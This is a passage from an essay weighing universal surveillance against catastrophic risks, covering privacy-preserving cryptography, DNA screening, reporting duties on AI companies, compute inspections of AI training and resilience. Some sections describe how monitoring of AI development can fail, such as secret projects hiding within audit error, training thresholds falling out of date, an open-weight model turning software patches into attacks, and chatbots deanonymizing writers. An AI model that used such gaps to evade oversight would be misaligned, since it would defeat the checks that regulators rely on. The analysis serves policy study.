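Someone who expects a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, and thinks lasting despotism would be equally bad, should therefore reject monitoring if it has more than about a one in 180 chance of producing such despotism. By Caplan's guesses, moving to a single world government would add nearly 25 percentage points to that risk. That would rule out a global system in every case in the table except the first, where the risks and benefits would be almost equal. But Caplan was considering a thousand years or more,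 and the chance of a catastrophe over that long could be well above 10 per cent.

The value of *k* depends heavily on how long each disaster lasts. The philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) supposes that humanity would survive for a million years if it avoided extinction, with 8 billion people alive at a time and an average life of 80 years. Extinction would then prevent 100 trillion lives, and even a one-in-a-million risk of it would mean an expected loss of 100 million lives.

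The enormous number of future people can't settle the question, because it raises the stakes of both extinction and despotism. It seems to justify almost any precaution against extinction, but a despotism that lasted a million years would affect the same 100 trillion people. If that despotism made their lives half as good, a one-in-a-million risk of it would be as bad as losing 50 million lives.

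Whether people could recover matters more. Bostrom counts the death of 15 per cent of humanity as devastation, but the survivors could probably rebuild, so a despotism that nobody could ever remove might well be worse. Extinction, however, is permanent, while a dictatorship might fall after seventy years, as the Soviet Union did. Even Caplan agrees that a small risk of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is otherwise doomed. But he doubts that people can tell when they are in that situation, since many problems that once seemed intolerable turned out to be bearable.

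Tabarrok goes further in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, arguing that giving a world government so much power would probably increase the total risk of existential catastrophe.

When the probabilities are this uncertain, it makes sense to avoid the mistakes that would be hardest to correct. A government that decided against monitoring could still build the system later if the threat gave enough warning, but once the system existed, a later government might not let anyone dismantle it. This is a good reason to wait, unless a dangerous technology could spread within days, as Bostrom fears. In that case, much would depend on whether engineers and lawmakers could design a system that was very hard to capture.

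## Can monitoring be built to resist abuse?

A police officer who wants to know whether a bag contains a bomb can open it and see everything else inside, or leave it shut and learn nothing. Garfinkel used this example to explain why people assume that more security must mean less privacy. But an officer with a sniffer dog needs to open the bag only if the dog barks. A perfect dog would reveal only whether the bag contains a bomb. The bag's owner can also see that the officer used a dog and hear whether it barked.

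A more accurate sniffer dog improves both security and privacy, since each false alarm exposes an innocent person's belongings, but the result also depends on the handler. In a 2011 experiment, Lisa Lit and colleagues told handlers that pieces of paper marked a scent, then had 18 dog teams search rooms that contained no drugs or explosives. The handlers reported more alerts at the paper than elsewhere. A monitoring system that works like a sniffer dog would also need safeguards against its operators.

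### What is structured transparency?

Structured transparency means designing a monitoring system so that only specified information reaches specified people for specified uses. The researcher Eric Drexler proposed the name, and *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) sets out the theory. The paper describes three problems with ordinary safeguards. Once someone has a copy of your data, you can't control what they do with it. Useful facts also come bundled with private ones, as when a driving licence that proves your age also shows your address. And appointing an overseer to prevent abuse gives one more person access to everything.

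In *Security without Dystopia*, Drexler describes controls that designers could combine. Each has an obvious weakness.

| Control | What it does | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Removes names and other identifying details | AI may identify people from what remains |
| Query limits | Cap how many questions investigators can ask | A few questions are enough to track a few people |
| Query filters | Allow questions about a case and block others | Someone has to decide which questions are legitimate |
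| Time windows | Open records only for a set period | Officials may copy them before the window closes |
| Sealed AI analysis | Software reads everything but reports only specific threats | Someone has to tell the software what a threat is |
| Multi-key permissions | Several people must approve a sensitive step | One government may appoint them all |

Redaction is much less useful now that AI can match anonymous accounts to their owners, as Lermen and colleagues showed. The blog post *Automated Deanonymization is Here* (2026) describes how identifying an anonymous writer required custom software in 2023 but now takes a one-sentence request to a chatbot.

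Query limits work well against mass surveillance. If a system could reveal only 1,000 identities a year, a government would need 30,000 years to identify 30 million opponents. But the government could identify the 100 most important organisers with a tenth of its yearly allowance, which might be enough to stop an opposition from forming.

Multi-key permissions can be both safer and more reliable than trusting one official. Suppose each key holder has a 10 per cent chance of approving an abusive request and a 90 per cent chance of approving a justified one in time.

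| Approvals needed | Abusive request succeeds | Justified request succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 59% |

Requiring three of five keys is better than one key on both counts. But the calculation assumes that the key holders decide independently. If the same president appoints all five and they always vote together, the chance of abuse is still 10 per cent.

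### How would the system handle one suspicion?

Suppose someone rents a workshop, has laboratory equipment delivered to a relative's address and writes a worrying message about viruses. A system based on Drexler's sketch might handle the case like this:

1. Sealed computers receive the rental, delivery and message records, which no official can open.
2. An AI connects the three records and looks for an innocent explanation, such as a job in biology. It finds none, so it reports a case number, the type of threat and a short summary, but no name.
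3. An investigator can ask a limited number of questions about the case, such as whether anyone has registered a laboratory at the workshop. The system refuses to answer questions about the person's politics.
4. The answers increase the suspicion, so the investigator asks for the person's identity. A judge, a police chief and an independent commissioner each hold a key, and two of them must agree.
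5. The investigator receives the name and the evidence relevant to this case. A biologist visits the workshop, and a senior officer decides what to do.

If the workshop turns out to belong to a new vaccine company, the police close the case, having taken up an afternoon of the founder's time. Most other innocent people never come to an official's attention. In Bostrom's panopticon, by contrast, a freedom officer would have watched the founder on several screens as soon as the software flagged suspicious activity.

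These protections take time. If the steps that involve people take a week, the system could cope with a long laboratory project but not with "easy nukes". For urgent cases, designers could let one official open a file immediately and have the others review the decision afterwards, but an official who wanted to abuse the system would then have a reason to call every case urgent.

### How can police find one phone without collecting the rest?

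In an American case known as the High Country Bandits, the FBI obtained records of about 150,000 users whose phones had been near any of three banks when robbers struck. One phone had been near all three, and its owner turned out to be one of the robbers. But the FBI had also collected the phone numbers of nearly 150,000 innocent people. Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016) point out in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance* that the public doesn't know whether the FBI kept those numbers or shared them.

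Private set intersection finds the entries that several lists have in common without revealing the others. In a simplified example, a number below 23 represents each phone, and three agencies choose the secret keys 3, 5 and 7. The first agency raises every phone's number to the power of 3, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder. The other agencies then do the same to the results with their own keys.

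| Place | Phones nearby | After all three agencies have scrambled them |
|---|---|---|
| First bank | 2, 5, 7 | 18, 15, 19 |
| Second bank | 2, 10, 11 | 18, 17, 14 |
| Third bank | 2, 13, 14 | 18, 6, 20 |

Only 18 appears in every row. Each agency reverses its own step for that number alone, and together they recover phone 2. Anyone could break this toy version by trying every key, so the real version uses numbers hundreds of digits long.

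The real version also stops the first agency from reading the lists. The lists arrive encrypted with all three agencies' keys, in a way that makes the same phone number look different each time, so nobody can compare them early. Each agency then removes its layer of this encryption and adds a layer of the kind in the table, which makes the same number look the same on every list while keeping it unreadable throughout.

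With 150,000 records, this took 10.5 minutes on three servers. Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum's original version, in *Catching Bandits and Only Bandits*, took almost two hours, which would still be fast enough for most investigations.

The technique can also narrow a search through a suspect's contacts. If everyone phones 30 people, following calls three steps outwards from one suspect reaches about 27,000 people, nearly all of them innocent. Segal and colleagues showed that phone companies could supply these people's phone numbers in encrypted form. The agencies could then reveal only the numbers that also appear on another list, such as a list of phones that were near a crime.

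Sometimes too many phones match. Suppose a city has a million people, and each of three banks has 50,000 of them nearby. If people's movements were independent, about 125 would be near all three by chance. The protocol lets the agencies see the number of matches before they reveal any phone numbers, and any agency can block the result by deleting its key.

The New York Civil Liberties Union's *End Dragnet Warrants that Trap Innocent New Yorkers* calls for a ban on geofence warrants, which expose innocent bystanders to the police. Private set intersection avoids much of this problem because nobody sees the bystanders' phone numbers. But a matching phone can still belong to an innocent delivery driver. The technique would also work just as well if the three places were protest meetings instead of banks.

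### How can an agency prove that it followed a secret rule?

Agencies often refuse to publish their rules for choosing whom to search, because plotters could use them to avoid detection. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement is true without revealing why.

Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and you want to convince a colour-blind friend that they differ. Your friend holds them behind their back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them to you again. You say whether your friend swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, you would be guessing, and the chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, your friend can be nearly certain that the balls differ, but still doesn't know which is red.

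A monitoring agency could use the same principle. First it would show its rule to a court and publish a "commitment" to it, which works like a sealed envelope. The public can't read the rule, and the agency can't change it later without anyone noticing. For each search, the agency would publish a mathematical proof that the committed rule selected that person. *Accountability in the Governance of Machine Learning* describes logs that would let the public check that every decision followed the same policy. The computer scientist Joshua Kroll's *Accountable Algorithms* covers cases where some or all of the policy stays secret.

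This would make it much harder for an officer to search for a former partner, because the rule normally wouldn't select her. But the proof covers only the calculation, so if the officer added a false report to her file, the rule might select her and the proof would still be valid.

In *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018) designed a scheme of this kind for secret surveillance orders in American courts. Judges, police and companies would publish commitments to their actions and prove that those actions were consistent with one another. The researchers found that the scheme ran efficiently at the scale of the whole federal court system. MIT News' *Holding law enforcement accountable for electronic surveillance* described it that year as a proof of concept, and the researchers were considering working with judges on a prototype.

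*Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, by Shafi Goldwasser and Sunoo Park, goes further and shows how a government could prove that it had obeyed a secret law. This is better than no check, but it could make secret laws seem more acceptable than they are. Segal and colleagues take the stricter view that a government may keep the details of an investigation secret but must publish any procedure that uses the private data of people who aren't suspects. Their view is more convincing, because voters can't object to a rule they have never seen. The police in Xinjiang, for example, could have kept their list of suspicious behaviour secret and still proved that they followed it perfectly.

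### Has any government used these tools?

Simpler controls are common. Banks look for money laundering in anonymised transactions, and census offices restrict the queries researchers can run on census data. The cryptographic tools have been harder to put into use.

Garfinkel said in 2018 that he believed the Estonian government had used one of them to catch tax fraud. Bogdanov, Jõemets and colleagues report in *How the Estonian Tax and Customs Board Evaluated a Tax Fraud Detection System* that the government had only evaluated a prototype. Estonia was losing more than €220 million a year in unpaid value-added tax. The government wanted companies to report their transactions so that software could look for mismatches, but the president blocked the law in 2013, partly because it would create a database of almost all the country's business secrets.

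The researchers proposed secure multi-party computation, in which several computers jointly calculate a result without any of them seeing the data. Suppose company A reports a sale of €700 to company B, and B reports the purchase as €900. A splits its figure into three random-looking numbers that add up to 700 (214, 381 and 105) and sends one to each of three servers. B does the same with 900, using 350, 90 and 460. Each server subtracts A's number from B's, which gives 136, −291 and 355. These add up to 200, so the tax office learns that the reports differ by €200 without any server seeing either company's figure.

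The tax office, a traders' association and a government registry would each have run a server, so the tax office couldn't have read the data alone. The researchers estimated that €20,000 of hardware could process a month of Estonian transactions in ten days. The tax office's existing system took three days to process tax returns. Officials accepted that the privacy protection was better than anything else available and weren't very worried about the price. But the design required their analysts to share their fraud-detection methods with the other two organisations, and the analysts didn't want to. Parliament revised the law, the president let it pass, and the tax office went ahead with an unencrypted system.

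The tax office chose the ordinary database even though it had a workable design that would have limited its own power. A security agency would probably be even less willing to share its methods.

Estonia did use the technology for research. *Students and Taxes* (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2016) describes how statisticians linked ten million tax records with education records to study whether students with jobs were less likely to graduate on time. That project produced statistics about groups, whereas a monitoring system has to pick out individuals.

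Costs can also rise quickly. Cybernetica, the Estonian company behind the technology, says in *Easily Discover Tax and VAT Fraud with Sharemind Technologies* that buying and maintaining hardware can cost public bodies more than the system is worth, and recommends renting computers instead. In another of its tests, described in *How to study price fluctuations in a privacy-preserving way*, analysing 3,843 rows of price data cost $31.50. Doubling the data raised the cost more than fivefold, to $165.

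Running a large AI model this way is much harder than comparing invoices. A 2023 paper on a system called PUMA reported that it took about five minutes to produce a single token with a fairly small language model. Methods have improved since then, but a system that had to read a whole country's messages would probably have to decrypt them inside a guarded computer, so its privacy would depend on the guards and the hardware as well as on mathematics.

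### Should citizens watch the officials too?

The writer David Brin proposes a different solution in *The Transparent Society* (1998), which is to let citizens watch the authorities too. This is often called reciprocal transparency. He imagines two cities with cameras everywhere. In one, only the police can see the pictures, while in the other, any citizen can look through any public camera, including those inside police headquarters. Brin expects cameras to spread whether or not people want them, so he would rather live in the second city.

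Public scrutiny of the police has sometimes worked very well. When a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd in 2020, the police first announced that a man had died after a "medical incident". A teenager's phone video showed the officer kneeling on Floyd's neck, and a jury later convicted the officer of murder. Published search records also helped expose a Milwaukee officer accused of misusing number-plate cameras.

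But recording officials doesn't help much if they control the recordings or face no consequences. In Washington DC, David Yokum and colleagues randomly assigned body cameras to more than 2,000 police officers and found no detectable effect on their use of force or on complaints. In a related objection to Brin, the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that if a police officer and a citizen each learn everything about the other, the officer gains more, because only the officer can make an arrest.

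Full transparency would also help plotters see whether investigators were watching them and help stalkers find their victims. A government could avoid much of this by publishing records of its searches after a delay, with the names of innocent people removed. This would give citizens most of what they need to catch corrupt officials, without exposing their private lives to each other.

*Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* also predicts that privacy will shrink, because fear of terrorism and war will lead governments to adopt mass surveillance, which will then spread to other uses. It therefore recommends systems to catch officials who misuse their access, and laws that match how people actually behave. If most drivers safely exceed a speed limit by 20 miles an hour, for example, tracking every car would make the existing limit absurd.

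Changing such laws would be useful even if the prediction is wrong, because governments would have fewer chances to prosecute their critics selectively. But lawmakers repeal old laws slowly.

The claim that mass surveillance is inevitable is weaker. Some readers objected that accepting surveillance for one purpose doesn't oblige anyone to accept it for another, and that a government needs "some sand in the gears" in case it starts doing harm. Laws can also end surveillance programmes, as happened with the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. People who treat the loss of privacy as certain may give up on limits that could have worked.

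### Who decides what counts as a threat?

Trask and colleagues warn that when designers build an "ideal" information system, we should always ask "ideal for whom?" In the police phone searches in Urumqi, for example, a sealed system could have revealed only the phones with matching files. That would have been impressive for privacy, but the police would still have investigated people for having readings from the Quran.

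Officials can also change the definition of a threat later. A law could require them to publish any new category of threat, wait a month and get several key holders to approve it. They could still keep the detailed warning signs secret from plotters. But no mathematical proof can show that a secret warning sign is related to mass murder, so independent reviewers would have to read the list and judge.

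Agencies can also redefine ordinary words. *What Does Privacy Mean Now*, a blog post about AI and spying, gives an example from 2013, when a senator asked James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least "not wittingly". He later compared the records to books in a library, and said that to him, collecting meant taking a book off the shelf and reading it. By that definition, the government could have a sealed AI read everyone's messages and still say it had collected almost nothing.

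### Can outsiders check the machine?

A zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that the approved AI model analysed a particular set of records, but not that the model is trustworthy. If someone had trained the approved model to ignore their friends, the proof would still be valid.

Guarded computers may also fail to keep data secret from the agency that runs them. Some processors have a protected area that is supposed to keep data secret even from the computer's owner, and they can produce a certificate of what software is running there. But in October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secrets from several such processors. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which foreign hackers usually lack but the agency running a monitoring system has.

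An agency could also copy the data before it reaches the sealed system. Cryptography can protect the encrypted copy but can't prove that no other copy exists. Inspectors would have to trace the cables, examine the sensors and protect employees who report a secret connection.

| What cryptography can do | What only institutions can do |
|---|---|
| Stop one official from decrypting records alone | Choose key holders who won't work together to abuse them |
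| Prove that a search followed the approved rule | Decide whether the rule is fair |
| Reveal that someone has altered a log | Read the log and punish abuse |
| Keep bystanders' encrypted records unreadable | Make sure nobody keeps an unencrypted copy |

The cryptographic protections are still worth having because they reduce the number of people citizens have to trust. An institution can watch five key holders more easily than 100,000 employees.

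### Would an emergency government switch the limits off?

After the September 2001 attacks, President Bush secretly authorised the NSA to collect Americans' communications records in bulk without court orders. The attorney general was supposed to certify that each renewal was lawful. In March 2004 the Justice Department refused to certify part of the programme, so Bush renewed the programme with his White House lawyer's signature instead. He halted the disputed part only after senior officials, including the director of the FBI, prepared to resign. That collection resumed a few months later with a court's approval.

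If the NSA had needed the attorney general's cryptographic key to read the records, another lawyer's signature would not have worked. Bush would have had to persuade the attorney general, replace him or order the NSA to build a new system without the key. Each would have taken time, and somebody might have told the public.

A determined government could still do any of these things, and after a catastrophe, frightened voters might let it do so openly. Building the sensors is the slow and visible part of setting up surveillance. Once they are in place, engineers might need only weeks to connect them to an unprotected computer. In this respect, even a monitoring system with excellent safeguards is more dangerous than no system.

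Destroying the keys could at least protect old records. If Dutch officials could have encrypted Amsterdam's population register so that opening it took three of five keys, any three key holders could have made it permanently unreadable in seconds by destroying their keys as German troops crossed the border, and nobody would have had to try burning it later. But this works only if the key holders recognise the danger in time and nobody has kept a spare copy. It would also let three corrupt or frightened key holders erase the evidence of a real plot.

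## Would narrower measures protect as well?

A chokepoint is a scarce material, service or device that a dangerous project needs, so inspectors can monitor it without watching everyone. Uranium is a good example. *DEFEND AGAINST PHYSICAL THREATS*, from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that studies emerging technologies, points out that ordinary people have no private reason to trade in uranium, so governments can look for nuclear weapons work without intruding on many lives. The institute expects biotechnology to be much harder to monitor because the dangerous processes are microscopic and use general-purpose equipment.

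That is a real problem for anyone watching a laboratory bench, but a much smaller one for DNA suppliers, whose software can check an order before anyone makes the molecule.

Resilience is a different approach, which limits the damage an attack can do. It can work even if nobody finds the attacker.

### Do DNA companies have to screen their orders?

On 5 November 2026 the White House made DNA screening, which had been largely voluntary, compulsory for part of the American market. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. Anyone with federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders, report suspicious ones and keep records for at least eight years.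 Except for some limited offline use, new benchtop machines must run only jobs that approved screening software has authorised.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology will set the standards and test whether dangerous orders can get through. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

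The policy's largest gap is that it doesn't cover privately funded buyers. Suppliers that serve only those buyers have little reason to pay for screening, and they can undercut companies that do. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to combine two pending bills into a law covering every supplier. Without a law, a future president could rewrite the policy.

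*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that several biosecurity experts welcomed the policy but saw other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worries that a plotter could split an order among suppliers so that none would see all of it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that the policy doesn't apply abroad or to benchtop machines already in use, and that biologists can alter a pathogen without ordering DNA. Other countries may follow, though. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep American customers.

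Even successful screening would leave gaps. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets 2030 targets of more than 80 per cent of suppliers screening orders and 90 per cent recognising dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure applies only to suppliers that screen, about 72 per cent of all suppliers would catch a dangerous order. The share of orders covered could be higher, because large companies are probably more likely to screen. But a plotter needs to find only one supplier that doesn't screen, which is why another target is to keep plotters from learning which suppliers are lax.

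This falls far short of the 99.9987 per cent that a single-release pathogen could require, but the measure intrudes only on people who buy DNA, and mostly on their work.

### Should AI companies report users the way banks do?

American banks must keep records of their customers' identities and transactions, and report large or suspicious transactions to the government. The Supreme Court upheld these rules in 1974, partly because they covered specific kinds of transaction and the government still needed legal process to get the records directly. De Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, considers similar duties for AI companies.

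Identity checks would help companies recognise banned users who come back, such as the Tumbler Ridge shooter. A central reporting system could also warn other AI companies, since a banned user can switch to a competitor. But a mistaken report could shut an innocent person out of every major service.

Banks' experience suggests that most reports would lead to no follow-up. A 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, found that 19 of them had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on 4 per cent of these reports. If that share held across all 19 banks, about one alert in 600 led to a follow-up. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2017 that about 10 per cent of European reports led to further investigation.

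The American figure may be too low, because investigators can use a report without contacting the bank, and the banks have an interest in making the rules look wasteful. Criminal investigators at the US tax agency said in 2023 that they had recently recommended cases for prosecution in which, more than 83 per cent of the time, banks had filed some kind of report on the main suspect.

These figures are compatible. Most reports are useless, but most people the tax agency wants to prosecute appear in at least one, so the reports are much better for looking up a known suspect than for finding a new one.

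Banks also report too much because regulators may punish them for a missing report but rarely for an unnecessary one. An AI company under the same pressure might report one in 1,000 of its users each year. With 500 million users, that would be 500,000 reports a year, compared with OpenAI's 200 referrals a quarter. If police followed up on 4 per cent, they would leave 480,000 reports unpursued.

The law could instead require companies to report what they find without requiring them to look, as American law does for child sexual abuse material. De Mello Barreto notes that this might encourage companies not to look. Chatbot conversations can be far more intimate than bank records, so courts might demand stronger safeguards. De Mello Barreto suggests scanning only for specific catastrophic threats, deleting records after a set period, and barring the police from using them to pursue other crimes.

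Checking identities only when someone wants advanced help with biology or hacking would also protect privacy. A teenager asking about sexuality would not have to show a passport. But no reporting duty would reach someone running an open-weight model on private hardware.

### Can inspectors find forbidden AI training?

Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and use a lot of electricity. If governments banned some kinds of training, inspectors could watch the large computing clusters instead of the public.

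In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log every job on their chips, including its purpose, the model involved and the chip-hours used. The companies would then publish the share of their computing that goes to making AI more capable. In one example, a slowdown would cut this share from 66 to 20 per cent. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic scheme wouldn't withstand determined cheating, but think that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6 per cent.

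That would be accurate enough to check whether a company had slowed its research, but not to rule out a secret project, because 6 per cent would be 60,000 chips if the company had a million.

Regulators often measure training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use, and 10^26 is a common threshold. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 8,000 years to reach that threshold, so a developer would need about 32,000 of them to finish in three months, and a cluster that large is hard to hide. A run of 10^25 operations would need only about 3,200 chips to finish in the same time, and those could fit in an ordinary data centre.

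This difference became much more important when Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. He wrote that algorithmic progress has contributed more than extra computing to the recent growth in AI's abilities. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that his colleague Sam McCandlish thinks a 10^26 threshold could miss capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June.

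But a lower threshold will also become outdated. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed for a particular dangerous ability by two-thirds each year. A run that needs 32,000 chips today would need about 3,600 in two years and 400 in four. Inspectors would have to watch many more clusters, most of them doing something harmless.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, calls the disclosure "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring computing. Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much computing the dangerous abilities need, and that Anthropic's strongest models probably used more than 10^26 operations.

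Leading companies also remain easy to find. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Kaplan himself calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need it to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. If that model is right, halving a company's research computing would slow its progress by about 27 per cent.

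Inspectors could therefore slow the leaders quite effectively, but each year they would get worse at finding a small group trying to reproduce the leaders' earlier work. They would also miss most individual misuse, because running a published model takes far less computing than training one. Companies with trade secrets would lose the most privacy. But Dean and Larsen's sample log records who ran each job, so auditors would need a version that hides customers' names.

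### How neglected is resilience?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience "the most neglected component" of society's defences against AI risks and say it must become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so keeping AI away from dangerous people can't be the only plan. The post announces their new research organisation, which will work on resilience, so they have an interest in saying the field needs attention.

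Other experts make similar complaints about biosecurity. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the US system "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain kinds of threat. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. In *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues plan for detection, response and recovery as well as prevention. As their title suggests, defences may also discourage attackers by making them expect to achieve little, though this won't work on everyone.

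Bostrom supports part of this agenda. He recommends "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, including better monitoring of disease outbreaks. He also says a vulnerability can close once people can afford protection that keeps the damage acceptable.

### Could a pandemic be made survivable?

Hospitals usually test for diseases they already suspect. Sequencing can find unexpected ones. Laboratories read all kinds of genetic material in sewage or patients' nasal swabs and look for a pathogen that is new or growing quickly. If infections double every three days, an outbreak found 15 days earlier is 32 times smaller.

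Sewage mixes material from thousands of people, so testing it reveals little about any one of them, provided the laboratory deletes the human DNA data it also collects. But a new virus may make up too little of the sample to detect until many people have it. A virus that spreads for weeks before causing symptoms would be especially dangerous, because hospitals wouldn't notice it at first either.

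Cleaner air can slow an outbreak before anyone knows about it. Suppose each infected person infects three others. If filters and ventilation halved transmission, and masks halved it again, each person would infect 0.75 others on average and the outbreak would shrink. Buildings could also use ultraviolet lamps. Ewan Eadie and colleagues reported in 2022 that one type removed more than 90 per cent of the airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber.

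Results among people are less impressive so far. In 2025, Andrew Shoubridge and colleagues published a randomised trial of ultraviolet lamps in Australian care homes. Respiratory infections were about 9 per cent lower with the lamps, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The lamps were only in shared areas, so residents could still infect one another elsewhere. Halving transmission across a whole society would be much harder than cleaning the air in one chamber.

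Faster vaccines would help most if other measures slowed the disease's spread first. Scientists designed a COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, but testing and manufacturing took most of 2020. Governments have since adopted a goal of having vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat. If 1,000 people were infected at the start and infections doubled weekly, about 20 million would be infected by day 100. If cleaner air and other precautions slowed the doubling to once every four weeks, the number would be about 12,000.

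Unlike universal monitoring of individuals, these defences also protect people from natural outbreaks and government weapons. They would do much less against a pathogen that spread through food or insects, or one designed to resist vaccines.

### Can AI repair software before attackers use it?

Software defenders can sometimes remove the flaw an attacker needs. In a 2025 competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 planted flaws in widely used kinds of software and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. AI has improved a great deal since then, so writing the repairs may soon be the easy part of removing flaws.

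Installing the repairs is often slower. A hospital may delay an update because it can't risk switching off a scanner, and some industrial equipment no longer receives updates. Meanwhile, attackers can turn published repairs into attacks, as the open-weight model GLM 5.3 did with repairs to Firefox. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) also warns that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they are learning to guard against its risks.

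Resilience therefore has to include backups, manual controls and networks that keep one break-in from spreading. If a water company can operate its valves by hand, an attacker who disables its computers may cause a week of expensive disruption instead of a catastrophe. These measures don't require monitoring what people do on their own computers.

| Measure | Who loses privacy | What it protects against | What it misses |
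|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | Buyers of synthetic DNA | Projects that need to order dangerous sequences | Unscreened suppliers, older machines, pathogens from other sources |
| Duties on AI companies | Users of hosted models | Plots that users reveal | Open-weight models on private hardware |
| Computing inspections | Owners of large clusters | Large forbidden training runs | Small clusters and published models |
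| Outbreak sequencing | Almost nobody, if laboratories delete human DNA | Late discovery of a disease | The first infections |
| Cleaner air and faster vaccines | Almost nobody | The spread of a disease | Other routes of infection, vaccine-resistant pathogens |
| Software repair and backups | Almost nobody | Known flaws and long breakdowns | Unknown flaws, equipment nobody updates |

### What if the ingredients are everywhere?

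Bostrom objects that one targeted measure, restricting materials, fails once the materials are as common as glass and batteries. How much this matters depends on the threat.

Some of what a biological attack requires is still scarce. Most people can't make long pieces of DNA at home, and most lack the laboratory skills. But every unrestricted benchtop DNA synthesizer weakens this protection, and some pathogens can be obtained from nature without any synthesis. Bostrom's reply is a strong argument against relying on DNA screening forever, but a much weaker one against filters and vaccines, which work the same way wherever the attacker got the materials.

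A cyberattacker may need no equipment beyond a laptop and a published AI model. These are already everywhere, and Bostrom is right that restricting them would be hopeless. But the attacker also needs a flaw in the target, which the target's owner can repair. Widely available attack tools are therefore less frightening than widely available bombs would be, at least for organisations that keep their software up to date.

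AI falls somewhere in between. The chips needed for a very large training run are scarce, but developers can't recall models they have already published. Kaplan's evidence suggests that more of the dangerous abilities will go from scarce to common over time. Once they do, defenders can still work on vaccines, software fixes and physical security to help thwart a person using the AI. Those defenses may not be enough against an AI that could find new kinds of attack faster than people could defend against them.

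### When would only universal monitoring fill the gap?

Narrow measures don't each have to be nearly perfect, because they can work together. Suppose DNA screening stops 70 per cent of biological plots, and cleaner air, detection and vaccines cut the deaths from the rest by 90 per cent. Expected deaths then fall by 97 per cent, the same reduction as if universal monitoring stopped 97 per cent of plots. If the most competent plotters all avoid the screening, the other defences still prevent 90 per cent of the deaths they would have caused. But if a pathogen would otherwise have killed billions, the remaining 10 per cent could still be hundreds of millions of deaths.

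Universal monitoring would add something that narrower measures can't if all of these were true:

1. Plotters could get everything they needed without passing a chokepoint.
2. No affordable defence could keep the damage tolerable.
3. Tips, informants and targeted surveillance would miss too many of the plotters.
4. The preparation would be visible and distinctive enough for a universal system to recognise, and slow enough for someone to stop.

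The "easy nukes" scenario clearly meets the first two conditions and probably the third, but it would fail the fourth if building the weapon took only an afternoon and looked like a household repair. The case for watching everyone is strongest when a weapon would overwhelm every defence and can be made from common materials, but making it takes weeks or months and doesn't look like any innocent activity. An untreatable pathogen that someone could grow with kitchen equipment might qualify, if cameras could distinguish the work from brewing beer.

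Today's threats don't clearly meet all four conditions. That could change gradually, for example as benchtop DNA machines spread, in which case governments watching a chokepoint would have some warning that it was failing. They would have much less warning if a single publication suddenly showed everyone how to do without it.
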